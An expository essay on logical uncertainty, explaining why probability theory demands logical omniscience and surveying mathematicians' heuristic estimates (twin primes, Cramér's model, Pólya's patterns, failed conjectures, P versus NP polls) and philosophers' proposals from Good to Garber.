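# Logical uncertainty: assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that are not yet settled

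## What it means to be uncertain about a mathematical statement

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth or falsity already follows from what one knows, so more thinking could reduce it without any new observation. The usual example is a distant digit of pi. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the digit in place 10^100 and supposes that readers will give each of the ten possible values a chance of about 1 in 10. The digit isn't random, since the definition of pi fixes it, but at present nobody can do better than this estimate. A server reached 314 trillion digits in November 2025, a record according to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*, but that is still far short of 10^100.

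Computation can remove this kind of uncertainty, as nearer digits show. Few people know the ten-trillionth decimal of pi, and a probability of 1 in 10 for each value is again sensible. *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* (Yee and Kondo, 2016) reports the result of a 94-day computation, which found that the digit is 5. The computer found it by arithmetic, using no facts about the world that a patient person with enough paper would have lacked.

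Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about the world that only observation can reduce. If someone tosses a coin behind a screen, for example, no amount of thinking will show how it landed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a technical paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts this with logical uncertainty using the example of a computer. Someone who knows which program the computer runs may still be unsure of its output, either because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, or because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and they have not worked that out themselves. Most real cases involve both kinds of uncertainty.

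Probability theory is well developed for cases like the coin, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing a probability after an observation. The same theory also gives an answer for the digit, but not one that a human could use. Explaining why requires a few terms from logic.

### Sentences, proofs and open questions

A formal language is a fixed set of symbols with strict rules for combining them. A sentence is a statement in such a language with no free variables, meaning no letters that stand for unspecified numbers. "x is greater than 3" is not a sentence, because its truth depends on x, but "for every x there is a prime greater than x" is one. Axioms are sentences assumed without proof. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the last sentence of a proof is a theorem. To refute a sentence is to prove its negation.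 Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers. These axioms cover counting, addition, multiplication and proof by induction, and "first-order" means that their variables range over numbers, not sets of numbers. The language is small, but mathematicians can use it to state claims about primes, digits of pi and what a given computer program will print.

An algorithm is a procedure explicit enough for a machine to carry out, and a quantity is computable if some algorithm can calculate it to any desired precision and then halt. An algorithm can check a proof. In principle, an algorithm can also find any proof that exists by going through all possible proofs in order of length. But the search may take longer than anyone can wait, and it never stops if no proof exists.

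An open statement is one that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 17 and 19 do, was still open in September 2026. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that some gap below 70 million recurs infinitely often, and by 2014 other mathematicians had lowered the bound to 246. CHIP's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) reports that in 2026 the mathematician Stadlmann lowered it to 240, the company Axiom Math to 212, and OpenAI, with its model GPT-6 Astra, to 186. Each step feels like evidence for the conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues ask how much evidence Zhang's bound provides, and nobody has a standard way to work that out.

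An independent statement is one that the chosen axioms can neither prove nor refute. The classic example for PA is the sentence saying that PA never leads to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA cannot prove this sentence if it is true, and that PA cannot refute it either if PA's theorems about numbers are true, as nearly all mathematicians believe. An open statement is one that nobody has yet settled, so it may turn out to be provable, refutable or independent. The value of the digit of pi in place 10^100 cannot be independent of PA, because a finite computation determines it and the steps of that computation, written out, form a proof.

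The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes thin out, recently changed status. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues named it, along with the twin prime conjecture, as a conjecture with plenty of evidence and no proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its library of theorems certified it a day later. The Clay Mathematics Institute, whose million-dollar prize requires publication and a two-year wait, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

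Before the checks were complete, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told the New York Times that the proof was probably correct and that he would be "98 or 99 percent certain". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes him at more length. His remaining doubt was largely logical, because the code was public and whether it proved the hypothesis depended only on the code. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Terence Tao had suggested a month earlier that humans and AI together might find a proof by 2050. The uncertainty in that forecast was mostly empirical, because when a proof would arrive depended on what people and machines did.

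### Why probability theory demands omniscience

Suppose that P gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms, which Yuan states for sentences in this form:

- P(T) = 1, where T is a trivially true sentence such as 1 + 1 = 2.
- If A and B are equivalent, then P(A) = P(B).
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

"Equivalent" here means that each follows from the other, given the axioms of arithmetic. Putting T in place of A in the last line gives the familiar rule that P(B) and P(not B) add up to 1. Now let A imply B, in the sense that the axioms prove "if A, then B". Three lines suffice to compare their probabilities:

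1. P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A), by the last axiom.
2. Since A implies B, the sentence "B and A" is equivalent to A, so P(B and A) = P(A).
3. P(B and not A) is at least 0, so P(A) is at most P(B).

The probability axioms require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. This is harmless for coins and weather, where it means, for example, that rain with thunder cannot be more likely than rain. In mathematics, it rules out uncertainty about any theorem. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be any theorem. The sentence "if 1 + 1 = 2, then B" is also a theorem, because B holds regardless, so P(B) must be at least P(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, its negation is a theorem, so the claim gets probability 0.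 Either way, the axioms rule out the sensible answer of 1 in 10.

The axioms of probability require an agent to know every logical consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that the dominant theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, since they assume that an agent can perform every computation relevant to a decision. Nobody believes that actual agents can do this, and a theory that assumes it offers no guidance to agents that cannot. Even careful agents fall short, because satisfying the laws of probability itself takes computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that estimates made with limited computation therefore cannot be expected to satisfy those laws. For arithmetic, logicians have proved that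 no algorithm can satisfy them.

Coherence allows doubt only about independent sentences, which the axioms of PA neither prove nor disprove. Many different structures satisfy these axioms, and Yuan explains that a coherent P amounts to a probability distribution over which of them is the true system of natural numbers.

An obvious repair is to require P(A) to be at most P(B) only once somebody has proved that A implies B. Several authors have tried versions of this, including the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this rule does not determine what probability B should have before then. Bloom and Demski describe another problem in *Logical Uncertainty*. Either "the googolth digit of pi is odd" or "the googolth digit of pi is even" is false (a googol is 10^100). In standard logic, a false mathematical sentence, together with the axioms, implies everything,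 including that the person betting on the digit will win a billion dollars. Somebody who gives each sentence a probability of a half and respects every implication must therefore give winning the billion a probability of at least a half, and should pay up to $500 million for the bet. A reasoner can safely give a falsehood positive probability only if they do not follow all of its consequences.

### Is 8051 prime?

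A person can reasonably be uncertain about a mathematical statement. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest around 1960 that gave him five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator. How likely is it that 8051 is prime, before any work is done?

The prime number theorem implies that about one in every ln N numbers near a large number N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 8051 is about 8.99, this gives a probability of about 0.11 that 8051 is prime.

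Next come a few easy divisions. 8051 is odd, it does not end in 0 or 5, its digits add up to 14, so 3 does not divide it, and division by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. Half of all numbers escape division by 2, two thirds of those escape 3, four fifths of the rest escape 5 and six sevenths of the remainder escape 7. The share that escapes all four is 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 = 8/35, or about 0.23. Every prime of this size escapes them, so Bayes' theorem says to divide the first estimate by that share:

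P(prime, given no factor 2, 3, 5 or 7) = 0.111 ÷ (8/35) ≈ 0.49.

The numbers around 8051 support this. Of the hundred numbers from 8001 to 8100, 11 are prime. Twenty-two of the hundred are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and half of those 22 are prime.

A composite number must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which for 8051 is just under 90, so there are 24 primes to try. The 23rd, 83, divides 8051 to give 97, and the probability that 8051 is prime falls to 0. Pomerance didn't get that far. He suspected that the examiners had a shortcut in mind, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and started dividing too late to solve the problem. The shortcut was to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

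The probability assigned to "8051 is prime" went from 0.11 to 0.49 to 0 without anyone observing anything about the world. Each figure was a fair summary of the work done up to that point, but the first two broke the axioms, because "8051 is not prime" was a theorem of PA all along. The method is also only approximate. If it went through all 24 primes without finding a factor, it would stop at about 0.91, although a number of this size that survived them all would certainly be prime. The shares multiply correctly over all the natural numbers, but near 8051 fewer numbers survive the full list than the product predicts. A theory of logical uncertainty would have to explain why 0.49 is a good answer after four divisions and when such a rule stops being trustworthy.

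### Betting against someone who has done the division

The classic argument for the probability axioms, developed by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, treats probabilities as betting prices. A reasoner who assigns probability 0.49 to "8051 is prime" will buy or sell, for 49 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if 8051 is prime. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the reasoner's own prices, that together lose the reasoner money for certain. If the reasoner also prices a ticket on "8051 is not prime" at 60 cents, an opponent can sell them both tickets for $1.09, pay out $1 on whichever wins, and keep 9 cents without knowing which one will win. Lowering the second price to 51 cents removes this guaranteed loss.

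Someone who has divided 8051 by 83 can still guarantee a profit. That person can sell the reasoner the first ticket for 49 cents and never have to pay out, or buy the second for 51 cents and collect the dollar. The reasoner is again certain to lose, because 8051 is composite whatever happens, so this is also a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells, writing in 1990, with the general point that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. A reasoner would therefore have to be logically omniscient to be immune to every Dutch book.

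Someone who prices a hidden coin at 50 cents will lose to a person who has peeked, and nobody calls them irrational for it. Under the classic argument, the reasoner who said 49 cents is irrational and the coin bettor is not, because the coin could have landed the other way but 8051 could not have been prime. That difference is real, but it hardly seems a reason to think worse of someone who has had time for only four divisions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) therefore considers a weaker standard, under which a Dutch book counts against a reasoner only if the bets in it rest on quick computations. Garrabrant and colleagues use a version of that idea in logical induction, their 2016 method for setting betting prices on sentences.

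### What a solution would have to do

Because coherence is out of reach, researchers have mostly listed what a good reasoner should do and then looked for a method that does it. Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen such desirable properties from the literature. The most basic is computability, which means that some algorithm must produce the probabilities and refine them as it runs. This excludes assigning 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, because no algorithm can do that. It also excludes serious proposals, including a distribution that Marcus Hutter and colleagues put forward in 2013, which no algorithm can even approximate.

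Coherence is still a goal for the long run. The beliefs that a reasoner approaches with unlimited time should obey the probability axioms, so its probability for "8051 is prime" should settle at 0. This requirement is weak on its own. Suppose a slow program is running on input 7. A reasoner could give probability 1 both to the claim that the program prints 0 and to the claim that it prints 1, correct itself when the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit. A reasoner should therefore also be approximately coherent along the way. Once it sees that the two claims exclude each other, it should give them probabilities that add up to no more than 1, even before it knows what the program prints.

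Neither kind of coherence determines which probabilities a reasoner should start from. The list therefore also requires a reasoner to learn statistical patterns, so that a claim, lacking anything better, gets a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true. For example, the probability that a late digit of pi is a 7 is about 10 per cent, and there would be reason to distrust someone who was almost sure, without evidence, that the digit in place 10^100 is a 9. The difficulty is deciding which claims are similar, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the requirement is hard to state formally. The number 8051 can be grouped with its neighbours, of which 11 per cent are prime, or with only the neighbours not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, of which half are prime. Because it equals 90² − 7², it can also be grouped with 89² − 7² and 91² − 7², and no number of that form is prime.

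A reasoner is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its claims turn out true, so that about 30 per cent of the claims it gives 30 per cent are true. Calibration does not determine what probability to give the claim that 8051 is prime. Someone who gives every number near 8000 an 11 per cent chance of being prime is calibrated. So is someone who first divides each number by 2, 3, 5 and 7, then gives 0 to those that divide evenly and about 50 per cent to the rest. The second person knows more about which numbers are prime, but calibration does not measure that difference.

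Non-dogmatism means assigning a probability of exactly 0 or 1 only to statements that have been refuted or proved, because Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from either value. A mathematician who gave the twin prime conjecture a probability of 0 could not have raised it as the proven bound on the gap between infinitely many pairs of primes fell from 70 million to 186. Starting at 1 would likewise prevent the mathematician from lowering the probability after a disproof.

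Introspection, which the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962, requires that a reasoner who knows something also knows that she knows it. Similarly, someone who gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 90 per cent should be confident that her figure is above 80. Even this is open to dispute, because people seem to know things without knowing that they do, and it is unclear how many levels of knowledge about their own knowledge they should need.

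The list of desirable properties is used because nobody has a definition of good reasoning about unsettled mathematical statements. Garrabrant and colleagues call it a major obstacle that it is "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Ordinary probability theory tests whether a reasoner avoids Dutch books, which exactly the coherent reasoners do, but only the logically omniscient pass that test when it is applied to mathematics. Scoring answers by their truth has a similar defect. It gives the best possible score to anyone who assigned probability 0 to 8051 being prime, when the aim is to judge the answer of a person who had not found the factor. That judgement depends on how much work the person could do and which patterns they should have noticed, and no accepted theory specifies either. It is also impossible to require every property on the list, because computability and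 coherence in the limit together rule out another: that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general law should become certain of it. Which property to give up is a matter of judgement. Two methods that keep different properties may assign different probabilities to 8051 being prime after four divisions, and finding the factor 83 cannot decide between them, since both probabilities then become 0.

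## How mathematicians estimate what they cannot prove, from the 1920s to today

Number theorists were estimating quantities they could not calculate long before anyone sought a theory of logical uncertainty. In 1923, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published a formula estimating how many twin primes lie below any given number. The formula agrees closely with actual counts of twin primes. Proving it would also prove the twin prime conjecture, and nobody expects a proof soon.

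### Twin primes

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) presents the estimate as a first guess followed by corrections. The first guess rests on the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until an argument shows a relation. For example, a number near n is prime with a chance of about 1/ln n. Nothing obvious connects "n is prime" with "n + 2 is prime", so the first guess for the chance that both are true is the product of their separate chances, about 1/(ln n)². Adding up this chance for every n up to 10^8 gives about 333,530 pairs of primes that differ by 2. The true number is 440,312, which is 32 per cent higher.

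The two events are in fact related, because if n is odd then so is n + 2. Hardy and Littlewood's formula corrects for this one prime at a time. Take an odd prime p. Two unrelated numbers both escape division by p with chance (1 − 1/p)². For n and n + 2 to escape, n must avoid two of the p possible remainders, so the chance is 1 − 2/p. The first guess therefore needs multiplying by

(1 − 2/p) ÷ (1 − 1/p)².

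For p = 3 this is 1/3 ÷ 4/9 = 3/4. The prime 2 is different because n and n + 2 are both odd or both even, so n has only one remainder to avoid. The chance is therefore 1/2, and the factor is 1/2 ÷ 1/4 = 2. For 5 the factor is 15/16, and for 7 it is 35/36. The first four factors multiply to 1.37, and the product over all primes is 1.3203. Multiplying 333,530 by that gives 440,368, only 56 more than the true count.

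The same method works for other pairs. One of n and n + 1 is always even, so the factor at 2 is 0 and the estimate is 0, which is right except for the pair 2 and 3. For n and n + 6, the factor at 3 is 3/2 instead of 3/4, so there should be about twice as many such prime pairs as twin primes.

An estimate of this kind can be wrong in two ways, which Christiano and colleagues call chance and defeasibility. Chance is ordinary scatter. For example, the corrected formula gives about 1.6 twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four, which is not very surprising. Defeasibility means that somebody may later notice a relation that changes the answer completely. Someone who had not noticed that one of n and n + 1 is always even would have expected, with probability 1, infinitely many n for which both are prime. That probability accounts for scatter but not for the chance of a missed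 relation, which is one reason for the attempts since 2022 to formalise such estimates.

### Cramér's random primes

In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér turned the first guess into a general method. He replaced the primes with a random set that contains each number n above 2 with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others, and conjectured that what is almost certainly true of the random set is also true of the primes. The longest gaps near x in the random set are about (ln x)² long. Among the actual primes, the gap of 1,132 after x = 1,693,182,318,746,371 is 92 per cent of (ln x)².

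Christiano and colleagues sampled the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing probabilistic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. Cramér's model was enough for about 30 per cent. They warn against taking these figures too seriously because, without formal rules, nobody can say how often an equally convincing argument could be found for a false conclusion.

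The model wrongly implies that an interval of length (ln x)³ starting at x should contain about (ln x)² primes, with a percentage error that shrinks to zero as x grows. Helmut Maier disproved this in 1985 by showing that, however far out one looks, some intervals have too many primes by a fixed percentage and others have too few. He used intervals that start just after a multiple of Q, the product of all primes up to some limit. The same positions in each interval share a factor with Q and so cannot hold a prime. The number of positions left differs slightly from the interval's length multiplied by 1 − 1/p for each prime p up to the limit, the same kind of mismatch that left the estimate for 8051 at 0.91 after all 24 divisions. Primes are spread evenly over the remaining positions, so the prime counts are off as well.

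Counting primes would not have revealed this. For intervals of length (ln x)³, Maier's method gives an excess of about half a per cent, but the number of primes ordinarily varies by about 1/ln x of the total. That variation is 2.4 per cent near x = 10^18 and falls to half a per cent only around x = 10^87.

### Fermat's equation

In 1971, Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam applied similar reasoning to Fermat's equation, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. There are about N³ ways to choose whole numbers a, b and c between N and 2N, and for each choice aⁿ + bⁿ − cⁿ is a number of size roughly Nⁿ. If every value in that range were equally likely, it would equal 0 for about one choice in Nⁿ. The expected number of solutions with a, b and c between N and 2N is then about N³ ÷ Nⁿ = N^(3−n), ignoring constant factors.

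For n = 2 this gives about N solutions at scale N, and there are plenty of right-angled triangles with whole-number sides. For n = 4 it gives 1/N. Adding up all the later scales, 1/N + 1/(2N) + 1/(4N) + ..., gives 2/N, so someone who has checked every number up to 1,000 should expect about 0.002 further solutions. Higher powers give even less. By this estimate, we should expect few solutions or none, and Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, showed that there are none.

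For n = 3 the estimate is wrong. It gives about one solution at every scale, and so infinitely many in total, but there are none, as Leonhard Euler argued in the eighteenth century. The estimate fails because solutions of cubic equations are not independent of each other. Such an equation describes a curve, and a line through two solutions meets the curve at a third, so one suitable solution can generate infinitely many. Drawing lines this way produces infinitely many solutions of a³ + b³ = 9c³ if negative numbers are allowed, including 1³ + 2³ = 9 × 1³ and 20³ − 17³ = 9 × 7³. The estimate is much the same for this equation as for a³ + b³ = c³, so only algebra can tell the two apart.

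Euler also conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. With four unknowns, the estimate is again about one solution at every scale. By 1967 a computer search had gone up to 220,000 without finding any. But in 1988 Noam Elkies published a proof that there are infinitely many, which disproved Euler's conjecture and agreed with the estimate. The smallest is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

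### Pólya's patterns

Probabilistic counts are only one source of confidence in a conjecture. George Pólya's *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) collected the others, largely from his own research. According to *Bayesianism in Mathematics* (Corfield, 2001), Pólya thought mathematics was the ideal place to study plausible reasoning because nowhere else do facts fit general laws so unmistakably. His main pattern is that if a conjecture A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible, and much more so if B had seemed unlikely. A becomes less credible when a statement that would have been a reason to believe it turns out to be false, and more credible when an incompatible rival conjecture fails.

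Franklin, in *Non-Deductive Logic in Mathematics*, notes that such rules follow easily from the axioms of conditional probability. Bayes' theorem says that P(A given B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ÷ P(B). The patterns then come out as follows:

- If A implies B, then P(B given A) = 1, so learning B changes P(A) to P(A) ÷ P(B). The smaller P(B) was, the larger the gain.
- If B implies A, then P(A and not B) = P(A) − P(B), so learning that B is false changes P(A) to (P(A) − P(B)) ÷ (1 − P(B)), which is never larger than P(A). Starting from 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, it falls to 0.43.
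- If A and C cannot both be true, then learning that C is false changes P(A) to P(A) ÷ (1 − P(C)).

One of Franklin's historical examples shows how strong the first pattern can be. Euler concluded by an unrigorous method that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... equals π²/6, and found that the two sides agreed to seven decimal places. Suppose he had given his formula a 10 per cent chance beforehand, and that a wrong formula would agree so well one time in ten million. Then the probability of such agreement is P(B) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 10^−7, and dividing 0.1 by this gives a probability above 0.999999 that the formula is right. Euler later proved the result.

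A coherent reasoner would have assigned P(B) = 1 from the start, and so would have learned nothing from this agreement. Pólya's patterns describe people who are not logically omniscient, but deriving the patterns from Bayes' theorem relies on rules that such people break.

### Conjectures that survived every check

Checking a conjecture case by case is the simplest use of Pólya's main pattern, because the conjecture implies each of its cases. Some conjectures have passed many such checks and still turned out to be false.

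A standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is the logarithmic integral li(x), which adds up 1/ln t for t up to x. In every table, the estimate is larger than the true count. At 10^8 it is too large by 754. But Littlewood proved in 1914 that which of the two is larger changes infinitely often as x grows. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the true count first exceeds the estimate before x reaches 10^(10^(10^34)). *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (Baker, 2024) cites a 2010 result that lowers this bound to a little over 10^316. Computers have found no example up to 10^19.

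The gap between li(x) and the count of primes, once suitably scaled, behaves like a constant lead plus many waves, one for each pair of roots of the function in the Riemann hypothesis. The tallest wave is only about a seventh as high as the lead, so the lead disappears only where many waves combine to cancel it. The waves depend on ln x, so going from 10^18 to 10^19 moves them no further than going from 10 to 100, even though it covers nine times as many numbers as all those before. The checks therefore covered only a short stretch of the waves, despite the huge range of numbers involved.

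One of Pólya's own conjectures failed for the same reason. Baker describes how in 1919 Pólya sorted numbers by whether they have an odd or an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has an odd number. Up to every point he checked, as far as 1,500, at least half the numbers were of the odd type, and he suggested in print that this always holds. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it fails somewhere below e^832, or about 10^361. The first failure is at 906,150,257. Mathematicians already had reason to doubt the conjecture, because it would have required exact arithmetical relations between the frequencies of the waves, which nobody expected to exist.

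The Mertens conjecture concerns a similar tally. The tally runs over the numbers from 1 to n, skipping those divisible by a square above 1. It adds 1 for each remaining number with an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 for each with an odd number. Franz Mertens checked the total up to 10,000 in 1897 and conjectured that it always stays between −√n and √n after n = 1. In computations up to 10^16, the total never reaches 0.6 × √n once n is past 200. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 by showing that the total exceeds 1.06 × √n for infinitely many n. They did not find a particular n, and a search is hopeless, again because of the waves.

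A probabilistic argument would have given the right answer about the Mertens conjecture. Franklin describes an old comparison between these scores and coin tosses. It makes the Riemann hypothesis plausible, because the hypothesis is equivalent to the total growing more slowly than any power of n with an exponent above 1/2. But in a series of fair tosses, the lead of heads over tails exceeds the square root of the number of tosses infinitely often, with probability 1. Anyone who took the comparison seriously should therefore have believed the Riemann hypothesis and doubted the Mertens conjecture, regardless of what the tables showed.

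The bunkbed conjecture, which Pieter Kasteleyn proposed in the 1980s, concerns a network of points joined by lines, with an identical copy above it and vertical posts connecting some points to their copies. Each line, but no post, is deleted with probability 1/2. According to the conjecture, a point u on the lower level is at least as likely to remain connected to another lower point v as to the copy of v. This seems obvious, since a path to the copy must also go up a post. Mathematicians proved the conjecture for several families of networks, and Olle Häggström proved the matching statements for random walks and for a standard model of magnetism. By Pólya's patterns, these results also made the conjecture more plausible.

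Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2024), in *The Bunkbed Conjecture Is False*, built a counterexample with 7,222 points, 14,442 lines and three posts. They started from a small structure by Lawrence Hollom with six links, each joining three points. A variant of the conjecture fails for this structure, where the two probabilities being compared are 12/64 and 13/64. They replaced each link with a network of 1,205 points that behaves like it. In the resulting counterexample, the two probabilities differ by less than 10^−4331.

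Gladkov and colleagues had earlier tried to refute the conjecture by computer. They tested every connected network with up to 8 points, then used a neural network to propose larger ones, with 20 or 30 points, on a cluster with more than 26,000 processor cores. They estimated the two probabilities for each proposed network from 4,000 random trials. The difference shrank below 0.01, close to the sampling error, and always had the sign that the conjecture requires. They say that in hindsight the search could not have worked. Their construction can be cut down to 82 points, but the difference is then around 10^−47, and detecting it would take about 10^94 random trials.

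### Whether checked cases are evidence

Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from such failures. Franklin (2016), in *Logical probability and the strength of mathematical conjectures*, holds that evidence supports a conjecture to a definite degree as a matter of logic, regardless of anyone's opinion, though that degree need not have an exact number. He adopts the economist John Maynard Keynes's idea of logical probability, a kind of partial implication.

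In his earlier paper Franklin used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, to show how much evidence there is to weigh. In its favor, computers had confirmed by 2004 that the first 10^13 roots lie where the hypothesis places them, and André Weil had proved a counterpart for related functions. Against it, one pair of roots near the 13,400,000th came very close to violating the hypothesis, and Littlewood's theorem showed that a pattern in the primes can hold throughout every table and fail beyond them. The historian of mathematics Harold Edwards thought that such observations made the computations worthless as evidence. Franklin considered this too strong, because it is unclear how far Littlewood's theorem bears on the roots. If the proof of November 2026 stands, the balance of Franklin's evidence favored the correct answer, but he gave no probability to score.

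Franklin also has to explain how evidence can support a theorem partially when the axioms imply it completely. He answers that both relations exist and people may know only one of them. Before the Greeks had proofs in geometry, measuring many equilateral triangles gave good reason to think that the next one would have equal angles, and the later proof did not make that reasoning bad. This account of what people know is persuasive, but it does not supply the probabilities. Franklin wants them to obey the usual axioms of probability, which give any theorem probability 1 on any evidence, so partial support needs some other rule.

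Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, denied that checking cases gives any support to a claim about every number. He argued that the sample is always biased, because people can only check small numbers, infinitely many larger ones remain, and size is known to affect how numbers behave. Franklin replied that the bias does not undermine modest predictions, such as that the second million digits of pi will look as patternless as the first. He added that biased samples still provide some evidence elsewhere, just as seeing only white swans in Europe gives some, though weak, reason to think that all swans are white.

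Baker has since withdrawn his conclusion. He still thinks the sample is biased, but now argues that the bias strengthens the evidence, just as testing a supposed limit on human strength on 1,000 professional athletes is better than testing it on 1,000 random people. Small numbers are unusually varied. The numbers up to 1,000 include many primes, squares and Fibonacci numbers, while a run of 1,000 much larger numbers may contain none. Small numbers also have most of the unusual combinations of properties that disprove general claims. For example, 2 is the only even prime, and 144 is the only square above 1 that is also a Fibonacci number. Baker adds that mathematicians start with the smallest numbers even when they could easily sample larger ones, although he admits that small numbers are also easier to work with.

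His new argument suits some conjectures better than others. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so a single peculiar number could refute it. Small numbers test it severely. A count like the one for twin primes predicts at least about 10^15 ways to write an even number near 4 × 10^18, the limit of the computer checks, as a sum of two primes, so any exception should have turned up early. Pólya's conjecture and the Mertens conjecture concern running totals over all numbers up to n. No special property of one number refutes them, and 1,000 varied cases hardly test them. Checked cases seem most valuable when there is also an argument that any exceptions should be small numbers.

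### Polls on P versus NP

Mathematicians rarely publish a probability for an open statement, but William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times on whether they think P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Gasarch (2002) called his first poll an attempt at "an objective report on the subjective opinion of this era". He gives the answers from all three polls in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, and the last column of the table is derived from them.

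| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP, share of all | P ≠ NP, share of those choosing a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 61% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 83% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% | 88% |

*Guess Which Way?* (2024), a post on a computer science blog, interprets the rise from 61 to 88 per cent as growing confidence. Most of the rise comes from fewer people answering "don't know". That answer came from 22 people in 2002, one in 2012 and none in 2019, when Gasarch switched from email to an online form that invited a choice between two answers. Among people who chose a side, opinion has barely changed.

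These percentages also count people and do not measure how confident each person is. If every respondent thought P ≠ NP was 60 per cent likely, all of them would choose it and the result would be 100 per cent. The blog post's figure of 99 per cent for experts in 2019 shows that nearly all of them agreed, but not how confident they were.

One question in the 2019 poll came closer to measuring strength of belief. Gasarch asked those who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three eminent theorists waking them at 3 a.m. to announce that somebody had solved the problem, then leaving without saying which way. Many researchers think a proof of P ≠ NP is very far off, whereas a clever algorithm could show P = NP tomorrow, so the news alone should make P = NP more likely. Of the 89 who answered, 72 still said P ≠ NP and 17 switched. Gasarch had expected more to switch and said he would have switched himself.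 Several respondents pointed out that the question was flawed because all three theorists he named were known to believe P ≠ NP.

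## Philosophers on reasoners who do not know every logical truth, from 1950

The betting argument of Ramsey and de Finetti implies that anyone who is only partly confident in an open statement such as P ≠ NP is irrational if the statement has a proof or a refutation. From 1950 onwards, a few statisticians and philosophers looked for a version of their theory of probability that would allow such uncertainty.

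### Good and Savage

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the British statistician I. J. Good made coherence relative to what a reasoner knows about logic at the time. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), traces the idea through Good's later papers, where probabilities "evolve" through thinking alone. One of those papers, from 1977, concerned computer chess. A chess program that looks one move further ahead may revise its estimate of who will win, even though the board has not changed and the rules had already fixed the result of best play.

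Garber knew of no place where Good had worked this out systematically, so he stated a rule himself. When a reasoner learns that A implies B, she must set P(B given A) to 1 and then adjust her other probabilities to make them as coherent as she can. Under this rule, coherence is a goal, and she may fall short of it at any given moment.

This rule constrains her very little. Suppose that P(A) is 0.5 and P(A and B) is 0.3 when she learns that A implies B. The two numbers must now be equal. She can lower P(A) to 0.3, keep it at 0.5 and raise P(A and B) to match, or raise both to 0.6. The rule permits all three, so it does not settle whether the discovery counts for A, against A or neither. It also treats logical and empirical learning differently, since Bayes' theorem gives a definite answer after an observation. Garber wanted to remove that difference. He thought it absurd to call someone irrational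 for not knowing the smallest prime above one million when nobody calls someone irrational for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

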